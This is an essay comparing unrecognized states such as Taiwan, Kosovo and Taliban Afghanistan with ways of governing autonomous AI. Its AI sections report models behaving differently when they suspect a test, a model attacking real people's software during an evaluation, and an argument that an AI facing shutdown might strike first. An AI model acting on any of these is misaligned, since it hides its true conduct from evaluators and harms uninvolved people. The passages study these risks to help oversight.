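Owen told Parliament that sanctions had steadily weakened the Rhodesian economy and had influenced the government's actions without determining them. The economy stagnated or shrank from 1975 to 1978, but the guerrilla war and a world recession were also to blame. For the first decade, sanctions seem to have strengthened the government politically. Smith's party won every white seat in the elections of 1970, 1974 and 1977. The political scientist David Rowe argues that sanctions helped keep white Rhodesians united, because farmers and manufacturers came to depend on a government that bought their crops and controlled their access to imports.

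North Korea's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018, according to the South Korean central bank. The sanctions were evidently hurting, because in February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if President Trump lifted the main ones from 2016 and 2017. But when the talks failed, Kim kept his weapons, and by 2024 the economy was growing by 3.7 percent, helped by Russian orders for its goods.

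Sanctions also changed who in North Korea earns foreign currency. Exports of coal, textiles and seafood had supported mines, factories and private traders across the country. Hackers and overseas workers bring money more directly to the state, which can spend it on weapons and on keeping officials loyal. CSIS links the growth of IT work to the decline in older sources of income. Sanctions have probably made North Korea poorer and tightened its government's hold on what remains, though the government's closure of the border during the pandemic contributed to both.

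The two cases differ mainly in what the neighbours wanted. Sanctions never cut Rhodesia off from the world, but they left it so dependent on South Africa that Vorster could force a concession within months once he chose to. China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade and could apply similar pressure, but it has not tried because it does not want a crisis on its border. Since 2023, North Korea has also been able to turn to Russia.

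### An AI that nobody answers for

Even an AI that earned enough to cover its costs would need someone to accept its money and supply computing power. The obvious places to apply pressure are therefore payment firms, cloud providers and the identity checks that both carry out.

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose building on those checks with the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would require every AI agent to be registered to an identified person or company that answers for it. An agent acting on its own behalf could not register. An agent that lost its owner would lose its credentials, and participating organizations would then refuse all dealings with it.

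Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that determined participants could still operate outside the system. They expect it to reduce harm more as more participants register, but are still testing by how much. If some jurisdictions stayed out, firms there could serve unregistered agents at a high price, as South African brokers served Rhodesia. A country with plenty of advanced chips would be a much more serious gap than a small country without data centers, which would be of limited use to an AI. The gap would be especially serious if other governments depended too heavily on that country's trade to penalize it, as Britain depended on South Africa's.

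## Taiwan: unofficial relations and an economy others depend on

Only 12 states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but it trades openly with most of the world and does not need the middlemen that Rhodesia and North Korea relied on. It conducts its foreign relations through offices and agreements that function as embassies and treaties under other names. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and many people believe this protects it from China.

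### The loss of the UN seat and of American recognition

The Republic of China, as the government in Taipei still calls itself, lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan. For another 22 years it held China's seat at the United Nations, including the permanent seat on the Security Council, without governing the mainland. The United States gathered votes to keep it in the UN, but a growing number of newly independent states sided with Beijing.

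In two votes on 25 October 1971, the UN General Assembly decided who would represent China. The United States wanted to give Beijing the Security Council seat and leave Taipei a seat in the General Assembly, although each claimed to be the only government of China. The Assembly first rejected, by 59 votes to 55, an American motion to require a two-thirds majority for expelling Taipei. It then voted 76 to 35 for Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the People's Republic and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's president. The resolution does not mention Taiwan. Beijing argues that it settled the island's status anyway, while the United States and several of its allies reply that it settled only who represents China.

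The United States switched its recognition to Beijing on 1 January 1979 and gave notice that it would end its defense treaty with Taipei a year later.

### An embassy in the form of a nonprofit corporation

Congress responded in April 1979 with the *Taiwan Relations Act*, which President Carter signed and which applied retroactively from the day relations ended. Under its central provision, references in American law to foreign countries, nations, states or governments include Taiwan. Taiwan can therefore sue in American courts, and its existing treaties with the United States stayed in force. The Act also protected Taiwan's property from any claim based on the recognition of Beijing. The later dispute over Venezuela's gold in London shows how valuable that protection was.

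The Act also replaced the embassy with the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a nonprofit corporation registered in the District of Columbia, through which the president conducts relations with Taiwan. American officials can leave government service to work at AIT and return to their old careers with their pensions intact. AIT staff can notarize documents and help Americans in trouble, as consuls do. Taiwan set up a counterpart in Washington, now called the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), and the Act asked the president to let it have as many offices and staff as Taiwan had before. An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code (2016) describes the arrangement as relations "without official representation or diplomatic relations".

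Japan invented this kind of substitute for an embassy when it ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1972, and dozens of governments have since copied it. The offices issue visas, promote trade and negotiate agreements, usually under names that mention Taipei rather than Taiwan. They work well enough that Taiwanese travelers have been able to visit the United States without a visa since 2012, under a program that the law reserves for "countries".

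But the Act is an American statute, so Congress could repeal it without breaking a treaty, and Taiwan could not challenge the repeal in an international court.

### How a nuclear agreement binds without a treaty

In December 2013, AIT and TECRO signed an agreement on civil nuclear power that shows how such commitments work.

American law forbids the export of reactors and nuclear fuel to any nation that has not signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, "nation" includes Taiwan, so Taiwan needed an agreement. The two governments could not sign one, so their unofficial offices did: the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). TECRO gave the assurances that the law requires from a foreign government, including a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The Taiwan Relations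 Act subjects AIT's agreements to the same congressional review as a government agency's. The president sent this one to Congress, and it came into force in June 2014.

Each side then had something to lose by breaking the agreement. If Taiwan enriched uranium, the United States could stop supplying fuel and equipment. The agreement had the same standing in American law as one with a recognized state, and the Act prevents officials from refusing an export license because the United States does not recognize Taiwan.

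Neither side could take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, but that probably matters little. In 1988, long before this agreement, the United States discovered that Taiwan was secretly working toward a nuclear weapon and made it shut down the research reactor involved. Taiwan complied because it relied on Washington for fuel and arms. An agreement between unofficial bodies can evidently hold if domestic law gives effect to it and both sides want the relationship to continue. However, the weaker side depends on the stronger one's goodwill, perhaps more than it would under a treaty.

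### Membership under another name

Taiwan belongs to several economic organizations that do not require members to be states. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum calls its members economies, which allowed Taiwan to join alongside China in 1991, under the name "Chinese Taipei". The World Trade Organization is open to any territory that has full control of its own trade policy, and Taiwan entered in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

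The long name Taiwan uses at the WTO has done it little practical harm. Taiwan can bring complaints against states there, and in 2016 a panel upheld most of its case against Canadian duties on steel pipe. Taiwan has far less access to bodies that admit only states. The World Health Assembly let it attend as an observer from 2009 to 2016, while its government was on good terms with Beijing, and then stopped inviting it.

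In September 2026 Taiwan tried founding its own organization, the World Alliance for Disaster Management. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) notes that President Lai Ching-te called it the first intergovernmental body Taiwan had established in 55 years, a period that began when Taiwan lost its UN seat. Meanwhile, Taiwan's allies were again asking the UN to include it.

### Twelve allies and a closed office

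Taiwan's 12 remaining allies are mostly small countries in Central America, the Caribbean and the South Pacific, along with Paraguay, Eswatini and the Vatican, according to ABC News' *China sanctions Paraguay and Belize officials over ties with Taiwan* (2026). Nicaragua switched recognition to Beijing in 2021, Honduras in 2023 and Nauru in 2024. In October 2026 China sanctioned Paraguay's communications minister and Belize's foreign minister, which was mostly symbolic because such officials rarely travel to China.

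Honduras might still restore relations with Taiwan. In June 2026 Taiwan said the two governments were discussing it, as Lagos (2026) reported in *Taiwán revela conversaciones con Honduras para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas*. Honduras denied this within days, and La Prensa's *Embajada de China respalda a Honduras por descartar vínculos con Taiwán* (2026) reports that China approved of the denial. A Honduran congressman visited Taipei in September, but relations remained severed.

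The more serious loss of 2026 was in Papua New Guinea, which had never been one of Taiwan's diplomatic allies. China announced in July that the country had decided to close Taiwan's office, a de facto embassy, according to AsiaOne's *China says Papua New Guinea has closed Taiwan's office in the country* (2026). Taiwan shut the office in November after repeated demands that its staff leave. Dominican Republic Post's *PNG leader says he closed Taiwan office to win China’s UN backing* (2026) reports that the prime minister, James Marape, explained the decision later that month. He had told Xi Jinping "I'll give you Taiwan", and he wanted China's support in the Security Council over Bougainville, whose people voted for independence in 2019. Papua New Guinea, as Bougainville's parent state, thus gave up its dealings with Taiwan's unrecognized government to help prevent Bougainville's recognition.

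Taiwan had been a major buyer of Papua New Guinea's gas. The Straits Times' *Taiwan shuts Papua New Guinea office and ends LNG buying* (2026) reports that Taiwan would stop buying liquefied gas, while an AFP report published alongside Marape's remarks describes a cut only in spot purchases, which are one-off deals outside long-term contracts. The purchases did not keep the office open. Papua New Guinea can sell the gas to other customers, but it has no substitute for China's vote in the Security Council. Closing an unofficial office also doesn't require breaking diplomatic relations, so a host government can easily trade it away.

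### What weaker authorities get from diplomacy

Few unrecognized authorities have Taiwan's wealth or foreign support. Western governments usually engage with them without recognizing them, and *Engaging Without Recognizing* (Kolstø and Blakkisrud 2022) traces how this idea developed after Russia recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia in 2008. The following year, the EU's envoy to the South Caucasus, Peter Semneby, presented a policy of "non-recognition and engagement" toward both territories. He put non-recognition first on purpose. Georgia feared that contacts would gradually turn into recognition, and Semneby himself warned that this could happen if the EU was not firm about the difference. The EU hoped to offer the Abkhaz an alternative to Moscow, but it never published the full policy, and worsening relations with Russia left little room for it.

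American practice depended even more on third parties. Scott Pegg and Eiki Berg read leaked US diplomatic cables about Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh, Northern Cyprus and Somaliland. According to Kolstø and Blakkisrud's summary, Pegg and Berg found that Washington's relations with a territory's patron state mattered most. Democratic institutions earned a territory some sympathy, and lobbying by emigrants earned it very little. This helps explain why Taiwan has done so well. Its patron is the United States, so American allies can deal with Taipei without risk of offending Washington.

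Long before Somaliland opened its embassy in Jerusalem, it had offices in cities such as Washington, London and Addis Ababa, where its envoys could meet officials, seek investors and keep in touch with emigrants. In 2020, Somaliland and Taiwan opened offices in each other's territory. Neither recognized the other, but Taiwan has since paid for scholarships and medical programs, more than most of Somaliland's other contacts have offered.

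Northern Cyprus has an embassy in Ankara, offices in several other capitals, and observer status in the Organization of Turkic States. Its leaders attend the organization's summits. But when the organization's Central Asian members met EU leaders in April 2025, they endorsed the Security Council resolutions that reject Northern Cyprus's independence. They wanted European investment, and the Turkish Cypriots had nothing comparable to offer.

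Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria went further than any of these and recognized each other as states. In 2006 they formed a community, issued joint declarations and promised to help each other, and they later agreed on visa-free travel. They gained little in practice, because all three depended on Russia and had little to sell each other, and Transnistria is hundreds of kilometers from the other two. Their recognition also persuaded no one else, since each had an obvious interest in calling the others states. Somaliland probably got more from Taiwan's unofficial office than Transnistria got from formal recognition by Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

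Western Sahara has the strongest formal position of the group and very little territory. The Polisario Front, its independence movement, proclaimed the Sahrawi Republic in 1976, and the Organization of African Unity seated it in the 1980s. Morocco, which claims the territory, left in protest. The republic then became a founding member of the African Union, and when Morocco joined in 2017, it had to sit beside the republic. Membership gives the republic a vote and a place at summits with other continents. Recognition can also have legal effects. In 2018 a court in South Africa, which recognizes the republic, ruled that the republic owned a shipload of phosphate that a Moroccan company had exported from the territory.

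Despite this, Morocco's army still holds most of Western Sahara, and the Sahrawi Republic's government runs refugee camps in Algeria. In October 2025 the UN Security Council backed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for talks. The republic governs much less than Somaliland does, although it has far more recognition than Somaliland ever had.

### Do chips protect Taiwan?

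People who believe in a "silicon shield" think Taiwan is safe because an attack would hurt everyone. The most quoted figure, that the island makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, comes from an industry study that found Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers in 2019. A later study for the American chip industry put the share at 69 percent in 2022, with the rest in South Korea, and projected 47 percent by 2032. In late 2026 the share is probably still well over half. It is higher for the newest chips, because TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, starts making each new generation there.

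A war or blockade would cut the factories off from the electricity, chemicals and foreign technicians they need, and production would stop. Makers of phones, cars and data centers would then run short of chips. Bloomberg's economists estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, though this includes sanctions and lost trade as well as missing chips. The prospect of such damage is supposed to deter China, whose own industry would suffer, and give other countries a reason to help defend the island. This kind of protection depends on what others would lose, unlike that of an armed group such as Hezbollah, which is hard to remove because it can fight back.

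The effect on China is the weaker half of the argument. Since 2022, American export controls have kept many of the best AI chips made in Taiwan out of China, so Chinese firms have less to lose if the factories stop. If the United States needs the factories more than China does, Beijing could even see stopping them as an advantage. Capturing them in working order is a less convincing motive for an invasion, because they could not run for long without Dutch machines, Japanese materials and engineers willing to stay.

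The other half of the argument is weakening too, because governments that depend on Taiwan have tried to reduce that dependence. TSMC has opened factories in Arizona and Japan and is building one in Germany. In January 2026 AIT and TECRO, which had also signed the nuclear agreement, signed a memorandum under which Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Chip factories take years to build, and the newest processes are still in Taiwan, so customers will need the island for some time. But the projected fall to 47 percent suggests that buyers who fear losing a supplier will pay for a second one.

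American military backing explains more of Taiwan's survival than its chip industry does. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and the United States helped Taiwan through crises in the 1950s and again in 1996. TSMC was founded in 1987 and did not clearly overtake its American rival Intel until the late 2010s, so for most of this period Taiwan had no "silicon shield". The Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to supply defensive arms and to keep the capacity to resist force against the island. It does not promise that American troops will fight, and it leaves the response to the president and Congress. Chips may well affect that decision, since a president could more easily justify a war for an island whose loss would cripple American industry. But they add to an existing military commitment, and it would be risky for Taiwan to rely on them alone.

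### An AI that customers can replace

Many companies now rely on AI, but that does not make them dependent on a particular model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned about American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment and wrote that replacing them "can take months of work". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one that was built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

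Six months is much less time than it takes to build a chip factory. An AI would be indispensable only while no rival could do the same work, and its customers would have good reason to look for a rival. It would also need to be able to withhold that work. Taiwan's factories would stop in a war, but a downloaded model keeps running on its users' machines.

A model can still be hard to remove if people don't know they are using it. Anysphere built a flagship coding model on a Chinese one, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified it. This obscurity might delay a model's removal, but it wouldn't give people a reason to defend the model once they discovered it.

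## Kosovo: earning recognition by meeting standards

Somaliland's leaders hoped that governing well would bring recognition, but nobody had promised them that it would. In Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, the United Nations published a list of what the local authorities had to achieve before anyone would decide the territory's status. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and more than half of the UN's members now recognize it, but the order of events makes it doubtful that good conduct earned that recognition.

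About 90 percent of Kosovo's nearly 2 million people were Albanian. Milošević ended the province's autonomy in 1989, and by 1998 Serbian forces were at war with an Albanian guerrilla army. The Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians from their homes, and withdrew after NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks in 1999. The Security Council's Resolution 1244 then put Kosovo under a UN administration known as UNMIK. The resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over Kosovo but left the province's final status open.

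### What earned sovereignty requires

Williams, Scharf and Hooper (2003), who are proponents of earned sovereignty, give its fullest definition in *Resolving Sovereignty-Based Conflicts*. They describe a process with three core elements. First, the parent state and the entity that wants to leave share sovereign powers over the territory for a time, sometimes with an international body acting alongside the parent state or in its place. Meanwhile, the entity builds governing institutions, usually with foreign help. A referendum or negotiation then settles the entity's final status, which other states accept through recognition.

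Williams and colleagues add three optional elements. Sovereignty can be phased, with the entity receiving its powers in steps. It can be conditional, with the entity having to meet benchmarks, such as protecting minorities, before it receives more powers or a decision on its status. And it can be constrained, with limits that continue afterward, such as a foreign military presence or a ban on joining another state. Only the conditional element requires the entity to earn anything, so earning is an optional part of the theory, despite its name.

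### Standards before status

In April 2002 Michael Steiner, the German diplomat who headed UNMIK, told the Security Council that it was too early to discuss Kosovo's final status and that he would set benchmarks instead, RFE/RL (2002) reported. He called the policy "standards before status". The standards covered eight fields:

- democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of displaced people and the rights of minorities
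- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with Belgrade
- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas

UNMIK identified 109 goals within these fields and presented them to the Council in December 2003, according to UNMIK's *Standards*. UN News' *Security Council backs set of written standards for Kosovo* reports that the Council said a review of progress would shape its support for the status process. The United States and its allies had proposed holding that review in mid-2005.

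The policy had a weakness from the start. UN News' *UN sees progress in Kosovo, Security Council told* reports that Steiner had also promised that Kosovo would not return to the situation before 1999. If Kosovo failed to meet the standards, it would stay under UN rule for longer, but the UN would have to keep governing a population that was losing patience with it.

### The riots and the decision to stop waiting

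On 17 March 2004, after news reports that Serbs had chased Albanian boys to their deaths in a river, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs, Roma and UN property across Kosovo. UN police later found no evidence for the story. Nineteen people died in two days of rioting, about 4,000 fled, and the crowds burned hundreds of houses and some thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries. The riots were a severe failure on two of the standards, minority rights and freedom of movement.

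The UN responded by moving toward status talks. Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to review the policy. That summer, Eide reported that many Albanians now saw the UN as an obstacle and that the standards were too ambitious to be credible. He recommended focusing on a few priorities and preparing for talks.

Eide's second report, in October 2005, advised the UN to begin talks on Kosovo's status, although by its own assessments Kosovo had made progress in all eight fields and completed none. Kosovo had done best at passing laws and setting up ministries. When a UN tribunal indicted the prime minister, Ramush Haradinaj, that March, he resigned and flew to The Hague, and there was no unrest. But the courts were weak, organized crime and corruption were serious threats, and unemployment was very high. Other people still occupied much of the farmland and business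 property of displaced Serbs, and returns had almost stopped. Most Serbs boycotted the central institutions. Eide argued that there would never be a good moment to settle Kosovo's status and that further delay would not produce better results. On 24 October, the Security Council agreed to open the talks.

Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led the negotiations. Serbia offered autonomy, but the Albanians would accept only independence. In March 2007 Ahtisaari recommended independence under international supervision. His plan gave Serb-majority municipalities wide powers, protected Orthodox sites and barred Kosovo from joining another state. A foreign representative could annul laws and dismiss officials. The plan thus kept many of the standards as obligations for Kosovo to meet after independence. Russia would not let the Security Council impose the plan on Serbia, so Kosovo's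 leaders declared independence on 17 February 2008 and promised to carry out the plan anyway. The United States, Britain and France recognized the new state the next day. Foreign supervision ended in September 2012.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. On 22 July 2010 the court answered, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law.

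The court reasoned that general international law does not ban declarations of independence. The principle of territorial integrity governs relations between states, so it did not forbid people inside Serbia from issuing one. The Security Council had condemned earlier declarations in Rhodesia, Northern Cyprus and Republika Srpska, but the court attributed this to their connection with an unlawful use of force or other grave violations, not to their being unilateral. It also found that Resolution 1244 did not bar the declaration, because the resolution had not reserved the final decision on Kosovo's status to the Council. Finally, it found that UNMIK's rules for local institutions did not apply because the signatories had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people and not as one of those institutions, a finding some critics considered too convenient.

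The court did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether its people had a right to secede, or whether other states had acted lawfully in recognizing it. It said these issues were outside the question it had been given. The opinion was advisory and not binding. It removed one legal objection to recognition, but it did not require any government to recognize Kosovo or give other separatists a right to secede.

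### Good government or the threat of unrest

On one reading, Kosovo earned recognition. In under nine years it built a parliament, a police force and a working administration from almost nothing, and it accepted unusually strong protections for its minorities. Several governments mentioned those commitments when they recognized it. The standards also gave foreign officials influence over Kosovo's leaders, who knew they could lose Western support if violence like that of March 2004 broke out again.

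On the other reading, Kosovo gained recognition because the riots convinced Western governments that staying there without settling its status was dangerous, and they backed independence. This explains the timing better. The UN had said it would not discuss status until Kosovo met the standards, but it changed its position after the riots, the territory's worst failure to meet them. In January 2006, before serious negotiations had begun, the six powers steering the process said that a settlement had to be acceptable to the people of Kosovo. Nearly all Albanians wanted independence, so this condition left few outcomes other than independence. President Bush said in June 2007 that Kosovo should be independent soon even if the talks failed.

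The governments that recognized Kosovo insisted that it was unique and set no precedent. If recognition had been a reward for meeting standards, any territory that met them could have earned it, including Somaliland, whose record of competitive elections was arguably better. Western governments thought Kosovo was unique because of the combination of Serbia's conduct in the 1990s and the long UN administration, and Kosovo's own government had produced neither. The standards seem to have influenced the terms of independence much more than the decision to support it.

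### Recognized by most states, but outside the UN

Kosovo's government claims that about 120 states have recognized it. Serbia says that more than two dozen of them have since withdrawn recognition, but Kosovo disputes most of the withdrawals. Outside counts tend to fall between 100 and 110 of the UN's 193 members. Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas recognized Kosovo in 2025, but no state had done so in 2026 as of 9 November, according to Morina (2026), in *Politika e Jashtme*. Commentators there blamed Serbian lobbying and a political crisis that had paralyzed Kosovo's diplomacy.

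Russia and China can each veto Kosovo's admission to the UN. Even without a veto, Kosovo would need two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Assembly, which is 129 if every member votes. Joining the EU or NATO requires every member's consent, and five EU states do not recognize Kosovo: Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia. All but Cyprus are also in NATO, as Genita C (2026) notes in *Çfarë po bën Kosova për t’ia ndryshuar mendjen pesëshes së BE-së?*. Better government in Kosovo cannot remove Spain's worries about Catalonia or Cyprus's worries about its own north.

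### South Sudan: status first

South Sudan received full recognition with hardly any institutions. Williams and colleagues include Sudan among their examples of earned sovereignty because a 2002 agreement gave the south wide self-government and a referendum on secession within about six years. But the agreement scheduled the referendum without requiring the south to meet any standards first. In January 2011, almost 99 percent voted to leave. Sudan accepted the result, and South Sudan became independent on 9 July and joined the UN five days later.

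South Sudan's new government took nearly all its revenue from oil and spent much of it on an army of rival militias whose loyalty depended on pay. In December 2013 a quarrel between President Salva Kiir and his former deputy, Riek Machar, turned into a civil war. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that the war had caused about 383,000 deaths by April 2018, from violence, hunger and disease. The government has repeatedly put off the country's first national election, and in 2024 it moved the date to December 2026.

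South Sudan's people had fought Khartoum for most of the previous half-century, and the promise of a vote had ended the fighting. Making them wait would have broken that promise and might well have restarted the war. Foreign governments could perhaps have demanded more of the south's leaders during the six years before the vote, when those leaders still needed foreign support.

Two other territories on Williams and colleagues' list, East Timor and Montenegro, also became independent and soon joined the UN. Indonesia and Serbia had accepted their departures, as Sudan had accepted South Sudan's. Kosovo, which was given 109 goals to meet, is still outside the UN because Serbia has not accepted its independence. The parent state's consent apparently counts for more than the quality of the institutions.

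### Conditional rights for an AI

The parallel for an AI would be legal standing, or more freedom to act, granted in stages for good conduct. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems of roughly human ability the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. At present a company can shut down or retrain any AI whose goals differ from its own. They argue that a capable AI would therefore do best to strike first, and that people, knowing this, would do best to strike before it. Trade would give both sides something to lose. In their simplest illustration, which uses arbitrary numbers, a successful surprise attack earns 10 points and ends the game, while each round of honest trade earns each side 4. After three rounds trade has earned 12, more than the attack, so the prospect of many future deals matters.

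Salib and Goldstein would grant an AI these rights without requiring it to pass a test. They would do so early, before any AI is dangerous, to signal that people intend to cooperate. The AI would keep the rights only if it met certain duties, such as not improving its own capabilities without human oversight, not buying weapons or political influence, and disclosing how it uses its computing power. This arrangement is closer to Ahtisaari's supervised independence than to Steiner's policy.

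The legal scholars Thomas Grant and Mihailis Diamantis and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson had already argued against legal personality for AI in 2017. They feared that people would use AI legal persons to escape liability, and that victims would have no effective way to hold these entities to account. Salib and Goldstein would answer that an AI with property can pay damages and has something to forfeit. They take more seriously the objection that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade. The duties are supposed to prevent this, but they work only if regulators can tell whether the AI is obeying them.

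### When the AI knows it is a test

Regulators might judge an AI by its conduct in tests, but current models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported the results in December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

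Good conduct is evidence that a model is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy model would be less likely to show it. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a test 99 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one that cannot recognize the test passes 40 percent of the time. If an examiner starts out thinking the two equally likely, a pass raises the chance that the model is trustworthy from 50 to about 71 percent. If the untrustworthy model recognizes every test and passes 99 percent of the time too, the chance stays at 50 percent.

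A trustworthy model might notice that it is being tested and behave no differently, so awareness of a test does not prove that a model is pretending. It matters more how much the awareness changes the model's behavior. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

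Bad conduct is informative even when a model believes it is in a simulation. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In later simulations of the incident, it often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure, even if the model believes the situation is simulated.

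Kosovo's politicians also knew they would be judged against public goals on a known date, so they had good reason to pass the laws that foreign officials wanted and to keep crowds off the streets until the review was over. Some of their cooperation faded once they had their status. In 2013, for example, Kosovo agreed to let its Serb municipalities form an association. More than ten years later it had not set one up, though Serbia had also broken promises.

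Kosovo had a milder version of this problem because it was tested in real life. If a Serb family returned home and its neighbors left it in peace, the family was safe whatever the neighbors' motives. Two million people also could not have kept up an act for years. Most tests of an AI use invented situations, where good behavior protects nobody and is useful only for predicting what the AI will do elsewhere.

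## Afghanistan since 2021: control without the seat, and the seat without control

After the Taliban, an Islamist movement, retook Afghanistan in August 2021, Western governments set conditions for them, as the UN had for Kosovo's leaders. The main condition was that the Taliban let girls go to secondary school. The Taliban refused, but many governments deal with them anyway, and Russia has recognized them. Diplomats of the republic the Taliban overthrew have kept Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations, though they control none of the country.

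The Taliban first ruled from 1996 until an American-led invasion drove them out in 2001. Over the next twenty years they built a second government alongside the official one. It is among the best-documented examples of rebel governance.

### Courts, schools and roads

Ashley Jackson's *Life under the Taliban shadow government* (2018) draws on interviews with 162 Taliban members, civilians, officials and aid workers. The Taliban set up courts first, with judges appearing around 2006 and numbering 500 by 2010, by one estimate. In many districts, a villager with a land dispute took a letter to the Taliban's district governor, who summoned the other side. A judge tried mediation, then heard witnesses, and could settle the dispute by the end of the day. The loser could appeal to a provincial court and then to a supreme court in Pakistan, though few dared. The state's courts were slow and corrupt,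 so people from government-held areas also used the Taliban's.

Taliban justice could also be harsh and arbitrary. In Helmand, a judge jailed a teenager who had accidentally broken another boy's arm. The injured boy's parents, who had only wanted someone to pay the medical bills, ended up begging for the teenager's release and paying his fine themselves. In *Courting Civilians during Conflict*, the political scientists Donald Grasse, Renard Sexton and Austin Wright compared districts over time and found that the courts settled serious disputes and raised support for the Taliban, but also helped the insurgents intimidate civilians and were associated with more attacks.

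The government and its foreign donors were already paying for a school system, so the Taliban did not build their own. They vetted the teachers, removed textbooks they disliked and docked the pay of staff who did not turn up. In February 2018 the education ministry's office in Helmand signed a ten-point memorandum with the Taliban. Most of the people Jackson interviewed thought the schools ran better as a result, largely because the teachers now came to work. The Taliban leadership said it did not object to educating girls, but Jackson found no girls' secondary school open in an area of heavy Taliban influence.

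Clinics worked in much the same way, and the Taliban took credit for services that their enemies provided. In 2017 the Taliban pressed aid agencies in at least 14 provinces for better healthcare, and clinics in Laghman province stayed shut for 45 days during the negotiations. In at least seven provinces the Taliban also collected most payments for the state company's electricity, sometimes with bills almost identical to the company's own.

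The Taliban's main income came from roads. Mansfield (2026), who has studied Afghanistan's illicit trade since the 1990s, estimates that they earned about $245 million a year by taxing trucks, compared with up to $35 million from drugs and $22 million from minerals. Two roadblocks in the north brought in more than half of the road money, partly from supplies bound for NATO and the Afghan defense ministry. The republic's side had about 180 roadblocks on the main highways, run by several institutions that charged unpredictable amounts. One truck driver told researchers that he had to bribe the government to pay its tax. The Taliban charged fixed fees and issued receipts, so a driver who had paid once could pass their other checkpoints. Jackson later wrote in an article for ICTD, a research center on taxation, that they also had a complaints procedure.

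### Why civilians complied

Many of the civilians Jackson met were confused or angry when asked whether they supported the Taliban. They did not feel they had a choice. In Kunduz the Taliban made men who missed prayers stand in a cold river, and mosques broadcast the confessions of people executed as spies. A family with a son in the police had to either hand him over or leave and lose its land. One Taliban commander said everyone needed two phone numbers, one for the government and one for the Taliban.

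But fear does not explain why the Taliban bothered with courts and school inspections. The political scientist Ana Arjona offers an explanation in *Rebelocracy* (2016), based on 74 communities in Colombia. Two were villages less than two kilometers apart that the FARC guerrillas controlled for about twelve years. In one, the FARC decided everything from land boundaries to divorces. In the other, local leaders kept settling disputes, and the guerrillas enforced only a few rules.

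Arjona thinks that whether rebels govern an area depends first on how far ahead they are planning. Rebels who expect to lose the area soon, or cannot control their own fighters, take what they can and leave civilians in disorder. Rebels who expect to stay want to rule, because ruling brings them taxes and information. How much they rule then depends on the community. If people trust their own institutions, especially for settling disputes, they can threaten to resist together, and the rebels accept a smaller role. Arjona calls this limited rule "aliocracy" and the more extensive kind "rebelocracy".

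This fits the Taliban fairly well. Their 2006 code of conduct told fighters to warn and then beat teachers who kept working for the government. By 2009, when they had more territory to lose, they had dropped the provision on attacking schools. Jackson found that communities with united and respected elders usually got better terms. *Rebel rule of law*, a study of the west and north-west, reports that Taliban courts took over much of the elders' work. On Arjona's theory, this would have left communities less able to resist.

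The elders' influence had limits. In two districts of Logar they argued for keeping girls' secondary schools open, and the Taliban compromised. The government then failed to send the female teachers that the Taliban required, and in one of the districts, visiting fighters pressed the local commanders to be stricter.

### From roadblocks to a treasury

Jackson's most important finding is that the Taliban usually began governing places before they held them. In the city of Kunduz, which the Afghan government officially held, shopkeepers and clinics paid Taliban taxes and a private university hung a curtain between its male and female students. A map of who held each district center would not have shown most of this.

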